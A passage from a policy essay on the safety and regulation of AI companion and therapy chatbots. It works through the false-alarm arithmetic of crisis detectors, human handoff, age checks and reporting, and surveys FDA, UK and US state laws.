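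It therefore seems reasonable to ask that a companion do at least as well as the help its users could realistically get instead, and better by a comfortable margin in conversations about suicide or psychosis.

### Crisis detectors

A crisis detector is software that checks conversations for signs of danger. Two measures of its accuracy are sensitivity, the share of at-risk people it flags, and specificity, the share of everyone else it does not flag.

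OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a chatbot has a million users and the same share are at risk, that is 1,500 people. A detector with 95% sensitivity would find 1,425 of them and miss 75. If its specificity is 99%, it would also flag 9,985 of the 998,500 users who are not at risk, so only about one in eight of its 11,410 alerts would be correct.

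This happens because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. A developer can adjust the detector to catch more of the people at risk or to raise fewer false alerts, but improving one usually worsens the other. The table shows three hypothetical settings.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | People found | People missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
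|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | 999 | 55% |

Real detectors may do better than this. In the Ash pilot, the detector flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians agreed with all 76. They also checked 1,200 random sessions for missed crises and found none. By the rule of three, the detector could still have missed a crisis in up to 0.25% of sessions, or about 19, in which case it would have caught only 80% of the crises. The separate audit of 20,000 Ash conversations found 80 cases that the detector had missed, although the chatbot had offered crisis information in nearly all of them.

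### What false alarms cost

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds. If the app shows a crisis line's number to someone who wrote that their commute is killing them, they will probably scroll past it. If the company sends the police, nearly 10,000 people in the example get a frightening and needless visit, and some may end up in hospital against their will.

Having staff read flagged conversations also exposes private messages to strangers, and most of those messages come from people who were never in danger. Users who find out may stop mentioning suicide. They would then lose one of the main attractions of a chatbot, and the detector would miss more people at risk.

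A sensible compromise is for the company to match its response to how certain it is that a user is at risk. The chatbot could first ask the user directly whether they are thinking of suicide. If this removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, more than half of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the system would also drop about 140 people who were at risk and denied it. The chatbot should therefore keep monitoring for signs of risk after a user says no.

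### Passing the user to a person

Jacobson told the committee that staff in the Therabot trial read every message in near real time and did their own risk assessments when necessary. This is probably the strongest safeguard anyone has used with a therapy chatbot, but it would be very hard to extend to everyone.

At the rates in the first example, ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users would set off about 9 million alerts a week. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 38,000 people working full time just to review them.

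A company might be tempted to hire far fewer. At Chase Chick's company, Gray Sky AI, a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation raises concerns. When a committee member asked how to prevent understaffing, Chick said rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users and hold those staff accountable if they can't keep up. Staff may also ignore alerts if seven out of eight are wrong. Brooke Trainum, who works on practice policy for a professional association, warned the committee that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts.

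There is little evidence on how much a referral helps. Clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed users to appropriate resources in all 76 flagged sessions, but this does not show whether anyone used those resources. A developer could learn more by asking users, with their consent, whether they called a number they were given and how they were a week later.

### Reminders and time limits

Many American states require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), New York, Colorado and three other states require a reminder every three hours for all users. California and three others require this only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

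Few people will use a companion long enough to see a three-hourly reminder that it is an AI. In the month-long study by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. The people who do see the reminder are probably the most attached, but most of them already know that their companion is an AI. Tom Maddox argued at the FDA meeting that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. He thought regulators might have to limit what such systems can do.

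Reminders make more sense when a user is confused. Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before first use, after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The last requirement would prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human when asked, but not from admitting that it is software and then falsely claiming to hold a licence.

Time limits have a better rationale, since safeguards can weaken in long conversations and some users stay up all night talking. California's new child-protection laws include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). It is unclear how much these limits reduce harm. A badly designed limit could also cut off a suicidal teenager mid-sentence, so the app would need to make an exception in a crisis and help the user reach someone before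 ending the session.

### Age checks and alerts to parents

Age checks let a company give teenagers a more restricted chatbot. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, by LaCasse, reports that the state's new law will require companies to offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID, and then delete the age data. They must treat anyone whose age they have not checked as a minor. This is better protection than a tick box for a 15-year-old who lies about their age, but an adult in distress may dislike having to prove their age before confiding in a chatbot.

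Age checks also do not protect vulnerable adults, such as the 26-year-old woman who came to believe that a chatbot had put her in touch with her dead brother.

An alert to a parent could save a teenager's life if the parent is kind and acts on it. But with the detector in the example, seven of every eight alerts would be false alarms. Some teenagers also have good reasons not to confide in their parents. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the agency's advisers saw chatbots as potentially useful to young people who can't see a therapist because of stigma or resistance from their parents. For these teenagers, an automatic alert could remove the benefit or put them in danger. A better system might let the teenager choose a trusted adult in advance, and alert the parents without the teenager's consent only in an emergency.

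### Reporting failures

Since some failures will get past every safeguard, companies also need to learn from them. The FDA's advisers wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report harm. Others at the meeting proposed a national registry, and two speakers from MIT wanted companies to let independent researchers connect to each chatbot and test it continually.

C. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association suggested to Scientific American that companies should have to report how often they detect suicidal thoughts, along with any suicide attempts or deaths they know of. California's 2025 AI companion law has a similar requirement. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

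Such counts are easy to misread, because a company that improved its detector would report more cases and might look more dangerous than a competitor that barely checked. Regulators would learn more from a random sample of conversations read by independent clinicians, together with detailed reports of the worst failures.

None of these safeguards has strong evidence that it prevents suicides or psychosis. Support for them comes from reasoning, simulated conversations, and a few studies of whether the software worked as intended. GAO found that experts doubt whether some of them work. I still expect a companion with a good detector and a quick way to reach a person to be safer than one without them, but a company should not present these safeguards as proof of safety.

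### Wellness products and medical devices

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none used generative AI for mental health. A year later it had still not authorised a chatbot for mental health care.

Most of these chatbots don't need the FDA's permission. The agency regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression has to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. A company that offers help with "stress" can usually sell its chatbot as a wellness product without that evidence. Wright told Scientific American that many apps call themselves AI therapy while denying in the small print that they treat anything.

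Ash shows how blurred the line is. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, told the FDA's advisers that Ash was a wellness product and that such products could remain low risk under existing guidance. He said the app repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. Yet the company recruited people with at least moderate depression or anxiety for its pilot, and their average depression score, 15.45, was in the moderately severe range. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued at the same meeting that the two categories overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

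### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On 6 November 2025, the advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that adults with major depression who were not in therapy would use on their own at home. They thought it could bring treatment to more people sooner, but wanted better evidence than most existing trials provide. They wanted trials to compare the chatbot with more than a waitlist, include patients like those who would use it, and count the dangerous cases it missed. In some of the testing, clinicians would supervise the chatbot closely at first, then give it more independence in stages.

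They were much more worried about selling the chatbot without a prescription. For people already diagnosed, they would consider this only in mild cases. Letting it diagnose depression by itself seemed even riskier, because a doctor has to rule out other causes, which current systems could not do reliably. They were most concerned about a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions, and about unsupervised use by children. They also feared that poorer patients would get software while richer ones continued to see people.

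Updates are another difficulty. The FDA can agree in advance to a plan for certain changes, so that a company does not have to apply again for each one. Jacobson wanted developers to do the continual testing and the agency to audit how they did it. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change so often. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, added that a company might use FDA authorisation to protect itself from lawsuits by injured users.

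The advisers' proposals are sensible, but they are only advice. The chair also said the meeting was not about widely available AI tools, so it did not cover ChatGPT, which most people seeking this kind of help use.

### The United Kingdom

Britain makes a similar distinction. In February 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published guidance on digital mental health products. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and on how much its software does. A page of advice about sleep would not qualify, but a chatbot that its maker intends to treat insomnia probably would.

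The MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. British medical device rules therefore also do not cover ChatGPT or most AI companions, however many people use them as therapists.

In 2023 the company Limbic obtained medical device certification for a narrower product, a chatbot that helps people refer themselves to NHS talking therapy and gathers information for their assessment. Because it is designed to help patients reach a therapist, it is much easier to defend than a product meant to replace one.

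### State bans on AI therapy

American states have gone further than the federal government. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. These professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, even under supervision.

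A psychologist who treated patients with Therabot would apparently violate the Act, even if they read every message. Yet the maker of an untested wellness app could try to use the Act's exemption for self-help material that does not "purport to offer therapy". The Act is also hard to apply to ChatGPT, since OpenAI doesn't offer it as therapy.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from claiming, even implicitly, that an AI can provide professional mental health care. It also bans any system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000. The first rule covers a chatbot persona that calls itself a therapist, but the second probably doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a user turns to for therapy, because it isn't specifically programmed for that.

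Tennessee has had a law on mental health and AI since July 2026. The bill its Senate passed in February banned AI systems presented as qualified mental health professionals, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Such a ban addresses deception but not bad advice.

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a company may not sell what users write or use it to choose advertisements for other products. The law covers any generative chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, so a disclaimer alone may not exempt an app. According to Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, a company also has a defence against some licensing claims if it keeps and follows a suitable safety policy.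 But Utah doesn't require anyone to show that a chatbot works, and the maximum fine is only $2,500 per violation.

### Laws on companion chatbots

By June 2026, MultiState had counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws, although it names only eleven. All of these laws require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, normally by referring them to a crisis line. Most of the laws exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, including virtual assistants, so it is debatable whether they cover ChatGPT. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

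In September 2026, California's governor signed another law, which will require chatbot developers to assess and reduce risks to children and submit to independent audits (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Developers will have to repeat and publish the assessments every year (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*). The law comes closer than most state laws to requiring evidence of safety, but the assessments concern risks to children.

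New York's governor signed the broadest of these laws on 28 October 2026. From January 2027 it will ban twelve kinds of feature for minors, including pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and encouraging self-harm. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the public will be able to file complaints on a website. The law covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, whether or not its maker calls it a companion. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a customer service bot is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The law therefore seems to cover ChatGPT when a minor uses it.

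| Rules | Main requirement | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| FDA and MHRA | Evidence for products with a medical purpose | General-purpose chatbots, most companions and wellness apps |
| Illinois | Only licensed people may provide therapy | Probably chatbots that don't claim to offer therapy |
| Nevada | No AI built for mental health care or claiming to provide it | General-purpose chatbots that people use as therapists |
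| Utah | Disclosure, privacy and limits on advertising | Scripted apps, and whether the chatbot works |
| California | Crisis procedures, plus risk assessments and audits for children | Whether the chatbot helps, and many risks to adults |
| New York | Crisis procedures and reminders, plus a ban on unsafe features for minors | Whether the chatbot helps, and unsafe features offered to adults who have proved their age |

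App developers, policymakers and mental health advocates told Fortune (2025) that the patchwork of state laws was not enough to protect users. The newer laws fill some of the gaps for children, but an adult with psychosis who confides in a general-purpose chatbot still has little protection under any of these laws.

### Whether strict rules leave only untested products

One objection to strict rules is that they mostly hurt companies careful enough to seek approval. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. People can still confide in ChatGPT, which no regulator has assessed for that purpose.

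Woebot, which researchers had tested in trials, is the usual example. In 2021 the FDA gave its maker a designation meant to speed up the review of a version for postnatal depression (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025), but it never authorised that version. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also wanted to add generative AI, but the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on language models. The company's next product will not go through the FDA.

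That last detail is the most worrying, because it suggests that the rules gave an experienced developer a reason to avoid scrutiny. But the FDA did not ban Woebot, which had been available for eight years without authorisation, and users' preference for more flexible chatbots probably also contributed to its closure. It is unclear how much users lost, since the average benefits of scripted chatbots are modest.

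Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the therapy app Yara AI, also closed his app, but for the opposite reason. He concluded that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). His decision shows that a careful developer may leave the market even without pressure from a regulator, though it is not evidence of how often such apps cause harm.

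Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois department that enforces the state's ban on AI therapy, said people should have care from "real, qualified professionals" instead of computer programs that harm patients (Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*). This is a good answer for people who can see a professional, but it does little for those who can't, and the ban doesn't stop them from using ChatGPT instead.

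FDA authorisation is worth having only if it is hard to get. If the FDA approved weak products to keep their makers in business, patients and doctors could no longer tell which ones worked. Authorisation can also bring in money. Bradley Karlin, who works for a federal health research agency, told the advisers that American insurers tend to favour digital treatments that the FDA has cleared and don't yet pay for standalone chatbots.

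The objection is strongest against rules that depend on what a company calls its product, because the company can avoid them by changing the name. Regulators could instead base duties on what a chatbot does and how many people it reaches. Any chatbot that regularly talks to suicidal users would need a tested crisis response and independent audits. One that claimed to treat depression would also need good clinical trials.

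Careful developers would then need an affordable way to enter the market. The FDA could let a therapy chatbot start with a few thousand patients while clinicians read every conversation, and relax the supervision as evidence of safety built up. It did something similar with clozapine in 2025, when it stopped requiring proof of a blood test before each prescription after more than three decades of experience with the drug.
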